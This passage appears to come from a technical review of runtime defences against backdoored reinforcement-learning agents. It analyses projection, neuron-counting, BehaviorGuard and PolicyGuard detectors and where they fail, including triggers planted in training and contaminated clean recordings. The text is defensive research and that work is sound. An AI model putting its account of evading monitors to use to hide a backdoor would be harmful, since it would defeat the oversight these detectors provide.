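The bound gives little information about very rare triggers, but many of those should remain in the cleaned observations, as the missing brick did. In Colorful Memory, every wall square takes every colour at some point, so the safe subspace includes all the colourings, even the trigger. The same goes for lava crosses, since lava can appear in any of the cross's squares.

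### When only part of the trigger lies outside

A trigger can also lie partly inside the safe subspace and partly outside it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the defence in software that controls mobile phone networks. The agent observes eight readings, such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength, over the last 20 steps, which gives 160 numbers. The safe subspace keeps 20 directions. The trigger is a set of false readings that resemble a worsening connection and make the agent degrade the service.

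They first kept only the part of the trigger outside the safe subspace. Projection then restored all the reward lost to four attacks, which differ mainly in how the attacker corrupts the training. The theory predicts this result because they had built these triggers to satisfy its main assumption. The next table shows the results for the full trigger. In the last column, the projection is replaced by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild clean observations.

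| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost reward recovered by projection | Lost reward recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Removing two thirds of a trigger was not nearly enough to disable it. The exact figures are less certain than they look, because Uddin and colleagues report 7.5% for SleeperNets in another comparison. They also conclude that the share outside the subspace predicts recovery by itself, but four attacks are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

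Uddin and colleagues also turned the projection into a runtime detector. It measures the distance between each observation and its projection, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds 99% of those in the clean recording. The AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 when the trigger lay outside the safe subspace. With the full trigger, it fell to 0.52 to 0.62, close to guessing, for the three attacks that projection could not stop. Triggered observations sometimes lay closer to the subspace than clean ones.

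The autoencoder did better because it isn't limited to flat subspaces. In the three-pixel example, it could learn that only three combinations of bricks occur, and it might fill in the missing upper brick. It needs only clean data for training, so a defender could build one. But a good autoencoder reproduces whatever occurs normally, which would include an in-distribution trigger that appeared often enough in its training data.

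In the same tests, a small classifier perfectly separated triggered readings from clean ones. But it learned from labelled examples of both, and the defender has no triggered examples.

The defence also depends on the recording being clean. When Uddin and colleagues made 10% of the recorded observations triggered ones, recovery from the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero. Far less contamination could defeat the original Breakout version. If one of 32,768 recorded observations contained a white 6 by 6 square on a black background, the square would add a direction with a variance of about 36/32,768 ≈ 0.001, far above the cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰. The defence would then treat the square as safe.

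### Lost score and running time

Yu and colleagues tested the projection defence again in 2026 as a baseline for their own method. They used the corner patch, which projection should be able to remove, and averaged the scores over 1,000 games.

| Game | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger shown | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 212.2 | 220.7 |
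| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 281.8 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 901.5 | 825.1 |

In Breakout, the cleaned agent scored about the same with and without the patch, so the projection had largely neutralised the trigger. But the projection also cut the agent's normal score by more than half, and a user would see that loss whether or not the agent was under attack. The Space Invaders result is harder to explain, because an agent that cannot see the patch should not play much better when it is there.

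These losses conflict with the full recovery that Bharti and colleagues found in Breakout, and the amount of recorded data may explain the difference. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues gave the projection defence 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 observations, many of them nearly identical. If they calibrated the defence the same way when they measured scores, the safe subspace was probably missing directions that the agent needed.

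The defence was also slow. Preparing the projection took 0.93 hours, and playing 1,000 episodes with it took another 1.29 hours, compared with 13.75 minutes for the undefended policy. Vyas and colleagues report a run time of several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

Preparation time grows with D³, where D is the length of the observation, and each projection takes about D² multiplications, or roughly 800 million for one Breakout observation. With 160 numbers and 20 directions, the network controller needs only about 6,400 multiplications per projection, so speed is much less of an obstacle.

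## Counting unusual neuron activations in a lava-avoiding agent

Projection and the autoencoder both work on observations, where an in-distribution trigger is hardest to recognise. Vyas and colleagues instead examined how the policy responds, by counting how many of its neuron activations fall outside their usual range. Their monitor, released as Neural Watchdog, appears to be the only runtime detector that its designers both built for an in-distribution trigger and tested on one.

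The idea comes from image classification, where researchers had found that a backdoor trigger produces a recognisable pattern of neuron activity. Vyas (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the experiment in more detail, explains that the idea is harder to apply to agents because an agent's activations change throughout an episode as it gets closer to its goal. These ordinary changes can hide the ones a trigger causes.

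### The agent and the cross

The test game is Parameterized LavaWorld, the grid with a river of lava and an extra row of three lava squares. Vyas and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, each for 60 million frames (game steps) across ten parallel copies of the game. One agent learned the ordinary game. The other also trained on layouts where the extra row crosses the river to form a plus sign. In those layouts, it earned +1 for walking into lava and −1 for heading to the goal, the reverse of the ordinary rewards.

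Both agents reached the goal in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without a cross. Vyas and colleagues do not report how often the backdoored agent walked into the lava when a cross was present, though Ashcraft and Karra's similar agent nearly always did.

### Comparing the cross with the goal

Before building a detector, Vyas and colleagues checked whether the backdoored agent's neurons behave differently in steps when a cross is in view than in steps when the goal is in view. The agent has learned that both the goal and the cross lead to a reward of +1, so a difference between the two should not come merely from approaching something rewarding.

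Vyas and colleagues recorded 3,682 steps from 1,000 episodes with the goal in view, and 3,219 steps from 1,000 episodes with the cross in view. They counted steps where the agent could see both as cross steps.

They then applied the Mann-Whitney U test to each of the actor's 256 neurons. The test compares every cross step with every goal step and finds the share of pairs in which the neuron is more active in the cross step. A share of 50% means that the neuron does not distinguish the two scenes. This share is also the AUROC the neuron would have if it were used alone to detect crosses.

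Nearly every neuron passed the test at the 5% significance level, but with so many steps, a share of only 51.4% is enough to pass. The correct threshold should be somewhat higher, because the test treats all steps as independent even though each episode contributed three or four. In the thesis, Vyas accepts that the large sample may explain why so many neurons passed.

Some neurons responded far more strongly to the cross than to the goal, and activations were generally more spread out when the cross was in view. A wider spread helps a detector that looks for extreme values, but it could also arise without a backdoor. In the original lava game, the goal is always in the same corner, whereas Vyas counts more than ten positions for the cross, so the agent may have seen a greater variety of scenes with the cross.

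### From activations to an alarm

The detector itself does not use the recordings of crosses, since a defender would not have them. It works in four steps:

1. Run the policy for 10,000 episodes without a cross and record the activations of each neuron.
2. Set a low and a high limit for each neuron. The low limit is the value that 0.5%, 1% or 2% of its recorded activations fall below, and the high limit is the value that 98%, 99% or 99.5% fall below. Three choices for each limit give nine versions of the detector.
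3. During deployment, count the activations that fall outside their neurons' limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. Vyas and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 80.

Suppose the recording contains 50,000 activations of one neuron, sorted from lowest to highest. The 2% limit is roughly the 1,000th value, and the 98% limit is roughly the 49,000th. If those values are −1.3 and 2.8, activations of 3.1 and 30 each count as one outlier, because the detector does not measure how far a value lies outside the limits.

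Some outliers will occur in normal play. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each neuron is outside its limits in 4% of clean steps, so 256 neurons produce an average of 0.04 × 256 = 10.2 outliers per step. The table shows the averages for all nine versions.

| Low limit | High limit 98% | High limit 99% | High limit 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
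| 2% | 10.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

For a network of 64 neurons, every figure is a quarter as large, so limits at 2% and 98% would give an average of 2.6 outliers per step. The averages would be lower if the neurons cannot output negative values, as is common, because a neuron that is often at zero has a lower limit of zero and can never fall below it.

The threshold has to be well above the average count. If the 256 neurons varied independently, more than 17 would be outside their limits in fewer than 2% of clean steps. But the neurons all respond to the same observation, so their outliers tend to occur together, with few in most steps and perhaps dozens in some. A defender would need to set the threshold from the counts in clean recordings rather than from a formula.

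Counting lets the detector combine many moderate changes. Suppose each neuron's clean activations follow a bell curve, and a trigger raises them all by one standard deviation. Each neuron's chance of falling outside its limits then rises from 4% to 14.7%, and the average count rises from 10.2 to about 38. A rise of 0.05 standard deviations would be just large enough to reach statistical significance in the Mann-Whitney test above, but it would lift the average count only to 10.3. Significance in that test is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work.

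The detector makes two comparisons per neuron at each step, or 512 in total, which takes far less compute than projecting a Breakout observation. It needs white-box access to read the activations, but no retraining.

Vyas and colleagues classify whole episodes as normal or abnormal but don't explain how they combine the counts from different steps. They may have added up the outliers over the episode, averaged the activations first, or raised an alarm at the first step that exceeded the threshold.

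Whether the detector counts outliers over a whole episode or at each step affects both the threshold and the usefulness of the alarm. Adding up the outliers from 256 neurons over 13 steps would give about 133 in a clean episode, more than any threshold tested. Raising an alarm at the first suspicious step would suit a user who wants to intervene, but any step could then cause a false alarm. If errors were independent, the detector could flag no more than about 0.23% of clean steps to keep false alarms to 3% of 13-step episodes.

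### Detection rates and conflicting details

The best version used limits at 2% and 98%. It raised an alarm in 92% of the episodes with a cross and 3% of those without one, and its F1 score was 0.94. The test set must have been close to balanced to produce that score. With 100 triggered and 100 clean episodes, 92 of the 95 alarms would be correct, which gives a precision of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.94. With ten clean episodes for every triggered one, F1 would fall to 0.83. Real triggers would be much rarer than in the test, which would lower precision.

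The AUROC figures also conflict. The introduction gives 0.96, while the results section gives a highest value of 0.98. One of them is probably a mistake, because Vyas repeats both in the thesis and describes each as the maximum. Otherwise, 0.96 could have belonged to the version with the best F1 and 0.98 to another version. The conflict makes little difference to the assessment, since joining the one reported point to the corners of the curve with straight lines already gives an area of 0.945, which makes either figure plausible.

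The number of neurons matters more, because it changes the expected count of outliers by a factor of four. Vyas and colleagues refer to 64 neurons where they describe the detector and 256 elsewhere, including where they explain their choice of thresholds. Most of the evidence favours 256:

- The authors' post on Bentham's Gaze describes a 256-neuron network.
- The instructions in the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog* code repository load a saved model whose name ends in "256_neurons", and train a new one for 60 million frames.
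- If the detector counted 64 neurons one step at a time, no count could exceed a threshold of 64, so there would have been no reason to try thresholds up to 80.

The figure of 64 may come from a different network. The thesis's general methods chapter describes a network with two layers of 64 neurons, trained for 80 million steps, but the detector chapter again gives 256 neurons and 60 million frames. Alternatively, the detector may have monitored only 64 of the 256 neurons, which would be consistent with the model's name.

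In the thesis, Vyas reports that the 10,000 recorded episodes total about 50,000 steps, or an average of five per episode. The original lava game places the agent and the goal in opposite corners of a 7 by 7 room, so a successful run takes at least 12 moves and a turn. If the layout is the same here, the recording cannot include every step of every episode.

One explanation is that the researchers kept only the steps with the goal in view, which averaged 3.7 per episode in the earlier comparison. The limits would then be based on neuron activity near the end of a run. A user who monitored the agent from the start could see a false alarm rate much higher than the reported 3%, because earlier scenes would produce activations that the recording did not cover.

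All the detection rates also come from one backdoored policy. If the test used 1,000 episodes of each kind, sampling error would be about two percentage points for the 92% rate and one for the 3% rate. More episodes would reduce that error but would not show how well the detector works on other policies with the same backdoor. A network trained from a different random start could distribute its response to the cross differently among its neurons. Checking this would require separately trained policies, such as the 37 backdoored ones that Ashcraft and colleagues analysed in Randomized LavaWorld.

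### Unusual lava or a planted backdoor

The detector separates triggered episodes from clean ones, but this does not show that it responds to the backdoor. The comparison of neurons is especially weak evidence because a scene with a cross contains at least five lava squares, whereas a scene with the goal may contain few or none. A neuron that responds to the amount of lava in view would activate differently in these scenes whether or not the policy had a backdoor. A fairer comparison would use scenes with the same river and the same row of three squares, but with the row moved slightly so that it no longer forms a cross.

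The detector's own test is stronger because clean episodes also contain the river and the extra row, so ordinary lava cannot explain the alarms. But the researchers had removed every cross from the recording used to set the limits, so the cross was new to the detector. Neurons might respond unusually to any arrangement missing from the recording, whether or not an attacker had used it as a trigger.

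The published analysis of neurons covers only the backdoored agent, but the clean agent that Vyas and colleagues trained could serve as a simple control. They could set the detector's limits from the clean agent's own recordings, show it the same crosses and count the alarms. If the detector raised an alarm in most of those episodes too, it would be responding to unfamiliar lava. If it raised none, they could rule out that explanation, at least for this game.

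### The trigger or the walk into lava

Even if a clean agent set off no alarms, the backdoored agent's alarms could come from its approach to the lava rather than from the sight of the cross. A clean agent doesn't walk into the cross, so comparing the two agents wouldn't separate these explanations. In the last steps of a triggered episode, the backdoored agent stands in front of lava and is about to step into it. This rarely happens in clean play, and the neurons in question determine the agent's next action.

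Two experiments would separate the trigger from the walk:

- The researchers could steer the agent into ordinary lava with no cross in view. Alarms in these episodes would show that the approach is enough.
- They could show the cross but override the agent's actions so that it keeps away from the lava. Alarms in these episodes would show that the cross is enough.

The agents failed in about 5% of clean episodes, presumably often by walking into lava. If the existing data showed that most of the 3% false alarms came from those failures, the detector would probably be responding to the agent walking into lava.

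An alarm caused by the walk could still be useful if it came early enough. The cross was in view for an average of only 3.2 recorded steps per triggered episode, and the episode ends when the agent touches lava, so the alarm has to come within two or three steps of the cross appearing. Vyas and colleagues don't report when the alarms came. They conclude that such detectors can prevent malicious actions, but they measured only whether each episode was classified correctly. To test prevention, researchers would have to stop or replace the agent's action after an alarm and count how often the agent then avoided the lava.

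The thesis is also unclear about whether the detector classifies agents or episodes. The experiment compared only triggered and clean episodes of the same backdoored agent, but Vyas describes the detector as telling backdoored agents from benign ones.

### Choosing a threshold without seeing the trigger

Nine pairs of limits and 80 thresholds give 720 detectors. Vyas and colleagues appear to have picked the one with the best F1 score on the same episodes they used to report the result. A detector chosen this way usually scores a little better on those episodes than on new ones.

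The resulting exaggeration is probably small. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, and most of the nine versions had an AUROC above 0.95, so the choice of limits mattered little. But a defender could not use F1 to make these choices, because calculating it requires triggered episodes.

To test how well the detector works when tuned only on clean data, the researchers would set the limits on some clean episodes and use others to find the lowest threshold that flags no more than 3% of them. They would look at triggered episodes only after choosing the threshold. If it matched the one in the original test, the detection rate for this cross would still be 92%.

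### Recordings that the defender could not make

The limits come from episodes without a cross. The researchers could ensure that no cross appeared because they knew the trigger and could turn it on or off in the code. A defender could not exclude crosses this way, so their recording would include any that occur naturally.

Crosses would do little harm if they appeared in fewer than 2% of the recorded steps, because the 98% limit would still fall among ordinary activations. Above 2%, the normal range would include some of the activations that the cross causes. If 5% of the recorded steps showed a cross, even a neuron that responded more strongly to crosses than to anything else would count as an outlier in only 40% of the steps with a cross.

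Whether this would happen depends on how often the game produces a cross. If the game places the extra row at random, a simple estimate suggests that a cross would appear in about 8% of episodes, though Vyas calls it extremely rare. The river fills one line of the 7 by 7 room except for a single gap. A row of three squares at right angles to the river has 35 possible positions, and on average about 2.9 of them complete a cross without blocking the gap, which gives the 8%. The figure would be 4% if the row were equally likely to lie parallel to the river.

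With 3.2 cross steps per triggered episode, crosses would then make up about 1% to 5% of the recorded steps, depending on how many steps of each episode the defender kept. This is enough to weaken the detector, and the narrower tails in the other versions would be affected sooner. The estimate could be far too high if the game restricts where the extra row can go. Randomized LavaWorld would not have this problem because crosses are far rarer there.

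As a control, the researchers should set the limits from a recording of the unmodified game, with natural crosses left in, and measure the detection rate again. They should also report how many crosses the recording contained. A high detection rate under those conditions would be much better evidence that the detector works against in-distribution triggers.

### Tests on other triggers

No one appears to have published a test of this detector on another trigger, game or policy. Vyas acknowledges in the thesis that all the experiments with the detector used a single MiniGrid environment. The position of the cross varies, but its shape and the agent's response stay the same.

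*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025; AAAI proceedings, 2026), a later attack paper by some of the same researchers, did not fill the gap. It tested a new backdoor against BIRD and SHINE, two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy, and neither worked. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHINE restored an agent with the older TrojDRL backdoor to an average of 20.9, but an agent with the new backdoor still scored −20.4.

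Vyas, Caron and colleagues conclude that neuron activations are a more promising basis for detection than observations. Their results show that two other defences failed, but not that the neuron detector would have succeeded. Testing it on the same backdoored agents would have been useful, although those agents' triggers were patches of pixels rather than in-distribution patterns.

Yu and colleagues list the neuron-counting detector among the methods that can detect a backdoor but not mitigate it. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, uses ten existing detectors for comparison. The neuron-counting detector is not one of the ten, though some of them also examine a network's internal activity.

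## BehaviorGuard: watching for drift in action probabilities

Counting neuron activations requires access to the policy network's internals, whereas BehaviorGuard (Yu et al., accepted at IJCAI 2026) monitors only the policy's output. It learns which action probabilities are normal for an agent and scores how far each step departs from them. If the departure persists, BehaviorGuard overrides some of the agent's actions. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger.

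### The drift score

The defender first records clean play and calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy gives to each action k. When the policy later gives that action a probability of pₖ, the drift score for the step is

½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)².

Suppose a game has four actions, each with a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the policy outputs 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first probability is three standard deviations above its mean and the others are one below, so the score is ½ × (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6. The average score over the clean recording is always half the number of actions, here 2, because each action's squared standardised deviation averages 1.

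The formula doesn't use the observation, so it measures whether an action is unusual for this agent in general, but not whether the action is wrong in the current situation.

Ashcraft and colleagues' agents in the plainer LavaWorld can only move forward, turn left or turn right. Suppose such an agent always gives its chosen action a probability of 1, and moves forward in 80% of clean steps and turns each way in 10%. A forward step then has a drift score of 0.24 and an ordinary turn 6.6. The agent enters lava by moving forward, so the fatal step would score as more normal than any turn.

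Colorful Memory is harder still because the key and the ball swap corners at random, so a clean agent turns each way about half the time at the end of the corridor. A triggered agent that wrongly turns left may produce the same action probabilities as a clean agent for which left was correct. A monitor that observes only action probabilities can't distinguish the two unless the trigger makes the agent hesitate.

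The score is much better suited to detecting the corner patch. A targeted TrojDRL policy repeats one action for as long as the patch is on the screen, and if the agent rarely uses that action in clean play, every one of those steps will have a high score.

### From single steps to an episode alarm

BehaviorGuard combines the scores from an episode into a plain average and a tail statistic, which is the share of steps with rare scores. It estimates how common each score is using kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each score in a sample and adds the curves together to form a smooth density. A step counts as rare if the density at its score is below a cut-off that 5% of clean steps fall below.

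The published algorithm estimates the density from the episode under examination, so it could miss a trigger that affects every step. If a trigger pushed every step to a score of 6, then 6 would be the most common score in that episode and no step would count as rare. Estimating the density from clean recordings would avoid this. Yu and colleagues set the cut-off from clean recordings, so the algorithm may be misstated in the paper.

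The method then expresses the average and the tail statistic as numbers of standard deviations above their clean means, adds them and divides by √2. For example, an episode that is two standard deviations above the mean on one and one above on the other scores (2 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.1. BehaviorGuard raises an alarm if this combined score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean episodes.

This threshold flags about 5% of clean episodes by design. If real triggers were as rare as the lava crosses in Randomized LavaWorld, which appear in an estimated 1 episode in 1,800, a user would get about 90 false alarms for every real trigger. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

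### Overriding the agent

The combined score needs a complete episode, so it comes too late to prevent harm. For prevention, BehaviorGuard uses a simpler alarm based on the drift score alone:

1. Flag a step if its drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean steps.
2. Do nothing until five steps in a row have been flagged.
3. From the fifth flagged step onwards, replace the agent's action with a stored reference action with probability 0.5. Stop when a step is not flagged.

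About 5% of clean steps exceed the limit. If these steps were independent, five in a row would occur once in 3.2 million steps. But they will cluster, so unnecessary overrides will be much more common.

The reference action is the one the agent most often took at the same step number in clean play. At step 300, for example, BehaviorGuard uses the agent's most common action at step 300, regardless of what the agent now observes. Yu and colleagues call this a lightweight reference that does not require the situations to match exactly.

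A delay of five steps is tolerable in Breakout, because the triggered agents that Kiourti and colleagues tested lasted 20 steps or more on average. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) points out that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, whereas one wrong move in the road-crossing game Frogger may cause immediate failure.

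The lava games are closer to Frogger, because a single step into lava ends the episode. In the recordings Vyas and colleagues made for their neuron monitor, the cross was in view for an average of 3.2 steps per triggered episode. In a typical episode, the agent would therefore be in the lava before BehaviorGuard could intervene. Even if BehaviorGuard intervened in time, the agent would still take the fatal action in half of cases.

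Acting on the first flagged step would remove the delay but interrupt many clean episodes. If 5% of clean steps were flagged independently, about half of all 13-step clean episodes would contain at least one flag. Replacing the flagged action with the usual one for that step could also be dangerous, because the lava moves between episodes and the usual action at step 6 may lead into it. Stopping or handing control to a human would be safer in such a game.

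### Recovery in Atari and multi-agent games

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games, three two-player contests, and two teams of cooperating agents. The trigger was the corner patch in the Atari games, the opponent's moves in the contests, and a visual texture for the teams. The teams are listed below by their training algorithms, QMIX and COMA. Atari results are average scores, and the rest are win rates.

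| Test | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger shown | BehaviorGuard, no trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 465.2 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 775.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,672.8 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 51.0% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 33.0% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 36.6% |
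| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| QMIX team | 99.1% | 21.9% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| COMA team | 95.1% | 35.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all the lost performance in every test and reduced performance little or not at all when no trigger was present. The projection defence roughly halved the normal scores in the same comparison. SHINE, a trigger-reconstruction defence like BIRD, did better than BehaviorGuard on Breakout and Space Invaders but slightly worse on the two-player contests.

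The Breakout result is surprisingly good. Once the override starts, about half the actions still come from the triggered policy, and the other half come from a list that doesn't depend on where the ball is. Yet with the trigger present and BehaviorGuard running, the agent scored more than it did with neither. It also scored about 50 points more than it did with BehaviorGuard running and no trigger, a gap too large to be chance over 1,000 games.

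Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above the clean level to "regularization effects" without explaining them. One possible explanation is that the games were partly repeatable. An Atari game without added randomness plays out identically if it receives the same actions, so the stored list could act as a recording of a good game. But the recording would stop matching as soon as the agent took a different action. Replacing the agent's actions with random ones rather than reference actions would show how much the reference actions contribute.

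Enlarging the trigger patch from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 made little difference to score recovery in Breakout, Seaquest and Pong, but the recovered score in Space Invaders fell from 783 to 652. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger triggers cause more detections and therefore more overrides. If so, the overrides themselves can lower the score.

### Other attacks and running time

Yu and colleagues also tried attacks meant to be harder to detect. In a reward-constrained attack, which Rathbun and colleagues call an "inception" attack, the attacker keeps the altered training rewards within the environment's normal range so that they don't look anomalous. In a sequential attack on Atari, a patch moves around the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the agent then misbehaves. In the cooperative version, the trigger is a series of actions by several agents.

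The table shows the share of lost performance that each defence recovered, where 1 means a full return to the clean level.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Reward-constrained | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Sequential, Atari | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequential, cooperative | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

BehaviorGuard leads on the reward-constrained attack because it never uses rewards. That attack, designed by Rathbun and colleagues, still makes the agent take one fixed action whenever it observes the trigger, so it should affect action probabilities much as the original corner patch does. The tests therefore cover many kinds of trigger and training but less variety in the agent's behavior once triggered, which is what BehaviorGuard measures.

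The main exception is the untargeted version of TrojDRL, in which the triggered agent acts at random. BehaviorGuard raised the score in Breakout from 212.5 to 495.4 and in Pong from 8.1 to 20.0, but Yu and colleagues found recovery less stable than for targeted attacks. They concluded that the method is more reliable against sustained drift than against isolated deviations, which include a single step into lava.

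BehaviorGuard is fast enough to run during play. Calibration on 1,000 episodes took 18.8 minutes. Playing another 1,000 took 16.2 minutes, 18% longer than the 13.75 minutes for the undefended policy. Calibration and play together took about 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for projection and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

### Drift without a trigger

Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a backdoored policy's action probabilities drift even when no trigger is present. They reason that the policy has to bias its probabilities all the time to make sure the backdoor fires. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the backdoored policy as indistinguishable from a clean one on ordinary inputs, which is consistent with their definition of a backdoor.

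A backdoor can permanently bias a policy, but it doesn't have to, because a neural network can learn to respond to a trigger while changing very little elsewhere. The false firings in Colorful Memory show that some leakage does occur, but training on near-misses reduced them, so a large permanent drift is avoidable.

The direct evidence comes from comparing the drift scores of clean and backdoored policies in Breakout and Sumo. The backdoored policies' scores were more spread out than the clean policy's in Breakout, with more extreme values, but more tightly grouped in Sumo. Yu and colleagues treat both patterns as signs of the same conflict between the normal task and the hidden one, but they do not state whether the trigger was present in these runs. If it was, the comparison shows only that triggered behaviour is unusual.

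Two clean policies trained from different random starts can favour different actions even without a trigger, so a difference between two policies may not come from a backdoor. To attribute the drift to the backdoor, the researchers would have to show that backdoored policies differ from clean ones by more than clean policies differ from each other.

A separate paper, *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), reported that backdoored policies could be reliably identified from discrepancies in how they evaluate observations. The method also worked on new environments and network designs in benchmarks from IARPA's reinforcement learning challenge. However, it classifies whole policies and does not detect triggers during play.

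### What the AUROC measures

BehaviorGuard's AUROC was above 0.90 on all four Atari games. Yu and colleagues describe this result in two ways, so it is unclear whether the AUROC is for detecting triggered episodes or backdoored policies.

The two-player tests are a little clearer. They used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game, so they appear to measure how well the method detects triggered episodes. But Yu and colleagues do not say whether the same policy played both sets. If a clean policy played the clean episodes and a backdoored policy played the triggered ones, the AUROC would reflect both the trigger's effect and any difference between the policies that is present even without the trigger.

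Three sets of episodes would separate these effects: one from a clean policy without the trigger, one from a backdoored policy without it, and one from the same backdoored policy with it. Comparing the first two sets would show how well BehaviorGuard identifies backdoored policies, and comparing the last two would show how well it detects triggers.

The override uses the step-by-step drift score instead of the combined score, so neither comparison would test it. Yu and colleagues report how much performance the override restored, but not how often it started after a real trigger or interrupted clean play.

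### Whose clean runs set the baseline

The result also depends on which policy produced the clean recording. Yu and colleagues refer to "clean executions" and historical logs but do not say whether these come from the suspect policy or a separate clean one.

If the recording comes from the suspect policy, the baseline means and standard deviations already include any permanent drift, so BehaviorGuard can detect only what changes when the trigger appears. A defender could make such a recording, and the false alarm rate should be close to the intended 5% as long as conditions stay the same.

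If the reference action probabilities come from a separate clean policy, the comparison would reveal permanent drift but also harmless differences between the two policies. A clean policy from another training run might then trigger alarms in far more than 5% of episodes. This option also conflicts with the threat model, in which the defender has only the downloaded policy and lacks the resources to retrain. A defender who had a trusted clean policy for the same task could use it instead of the downloaded one.

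*TMT*, the detector for camera-guided robot policies, avoids this ambiguity. Its baseline comes from the suspect policy's own trigger-free runs, and its alarm thresholds come from a separate set of such runs.

### The triggers in the tests

Yu and colleagues used only patches as triggers in their Atari tests, and used textures and sequences of agents' actions in their cooperative tests. They did not test any trigger that was an in-distribution arrangement of scenery, such as a lava cross or a pattern of wall colours.

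The opponent's moves in the two-player contests are in-distribution, though, so these contests are the most relevant evidence for the method. BehaviorGuard's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, and it detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a 1% false positive rate.

Those results required an extra measurement, the density change rate, which is how much the estimated density of the drift scores changes from one step to the next. Without it, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.84, and the detection rate to between 45% and 52%. The tight grouping of scores in Sumo may explain part of the difference, since the basic alarm flags scores that are unusually high or rare.

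It is also unclear how Yu and colleagues calculated the drift score in these two-player games. The formula adds up the probabilities of separate actions, but they describe the games as having continuous actions, such as how hard to move a joint. They also report successful overrides in these games, yet list applying the override to continuous-action policies as future work.

A lava cross would be a harder test for BehaviorGuard than a motionless opponent. Wang and colleagues' victims keep playing to lose for many steps after the trigger, which gives a monitor many unusual actions to measure. A lava agent may need only a few ordinary forward steps to enter the lava. A direct test would run BehaviorGuard on Ashcraft and colleagues' policies and measure how often it detects the backdoor before the agent enters the lava.

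Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard depends on its clean baseline and may need recalibrating when conditions change, such as when an agent receives an update or meets new opponents. A new opponent can change the agent's normal action probabilities, and BehaviorGuard could flag that change as a backdoor. Yu and colleagues also have not tested attackers who deliberately train a policy to minimise drift, although their threat model includes such attackers because it gives the attacker full control of training.

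## PolicyGuard: measuring how unfamiliar each state and action is

BehaviorGuard scores an agent's actions without regard to what the agent is observing. PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented at the ICML conference in 2026, scores the two together. It compares each pair of state and action with recordings of clean play, and gives a high score to pairs unlike any it has recorded. ("State" here means the agent's observation.)

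### Variance as a measure of unfamiliarity

PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a method for estimating an unknown function from examples. For any input, the Gaussian process returns an estimate and a posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is given the examples.

It depends on a kernel k, a formula for how closely two inputs are related. PolicyGuard's kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Without any examples, the variance is 1 everywhere. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give the standard formula for the variance at an input x once there are examples:

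v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c.

Here c lists the kernel values between x and each example, K holds the kernel values between each pair of examples, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise in the examples. The subtracted term is large when x is close to the examples and near zero when x is far from all of them. The examples' outputs do not appear in the formula, so the variance depends only on where the examples lie.

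If n examples share a single point at distance τ from x, the formula simplifies to 1 − k(τ)²/(1 + σ²/n). The table uses k(τ) = exp(−τ²/2) and σ² = 0.1.

| Distance from the examples | Variance with 1 example | Variance with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A hundred examples at one location remove nearly all the uncertainty there and almost none two units away. A detector can therefore treat high variance as a sign that the recording contains nothing similar.

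### From 20,000 episodes to a score for one step

PolicyGuard works in five steps:

1. Record 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in the clean environment, including the final reward of each.
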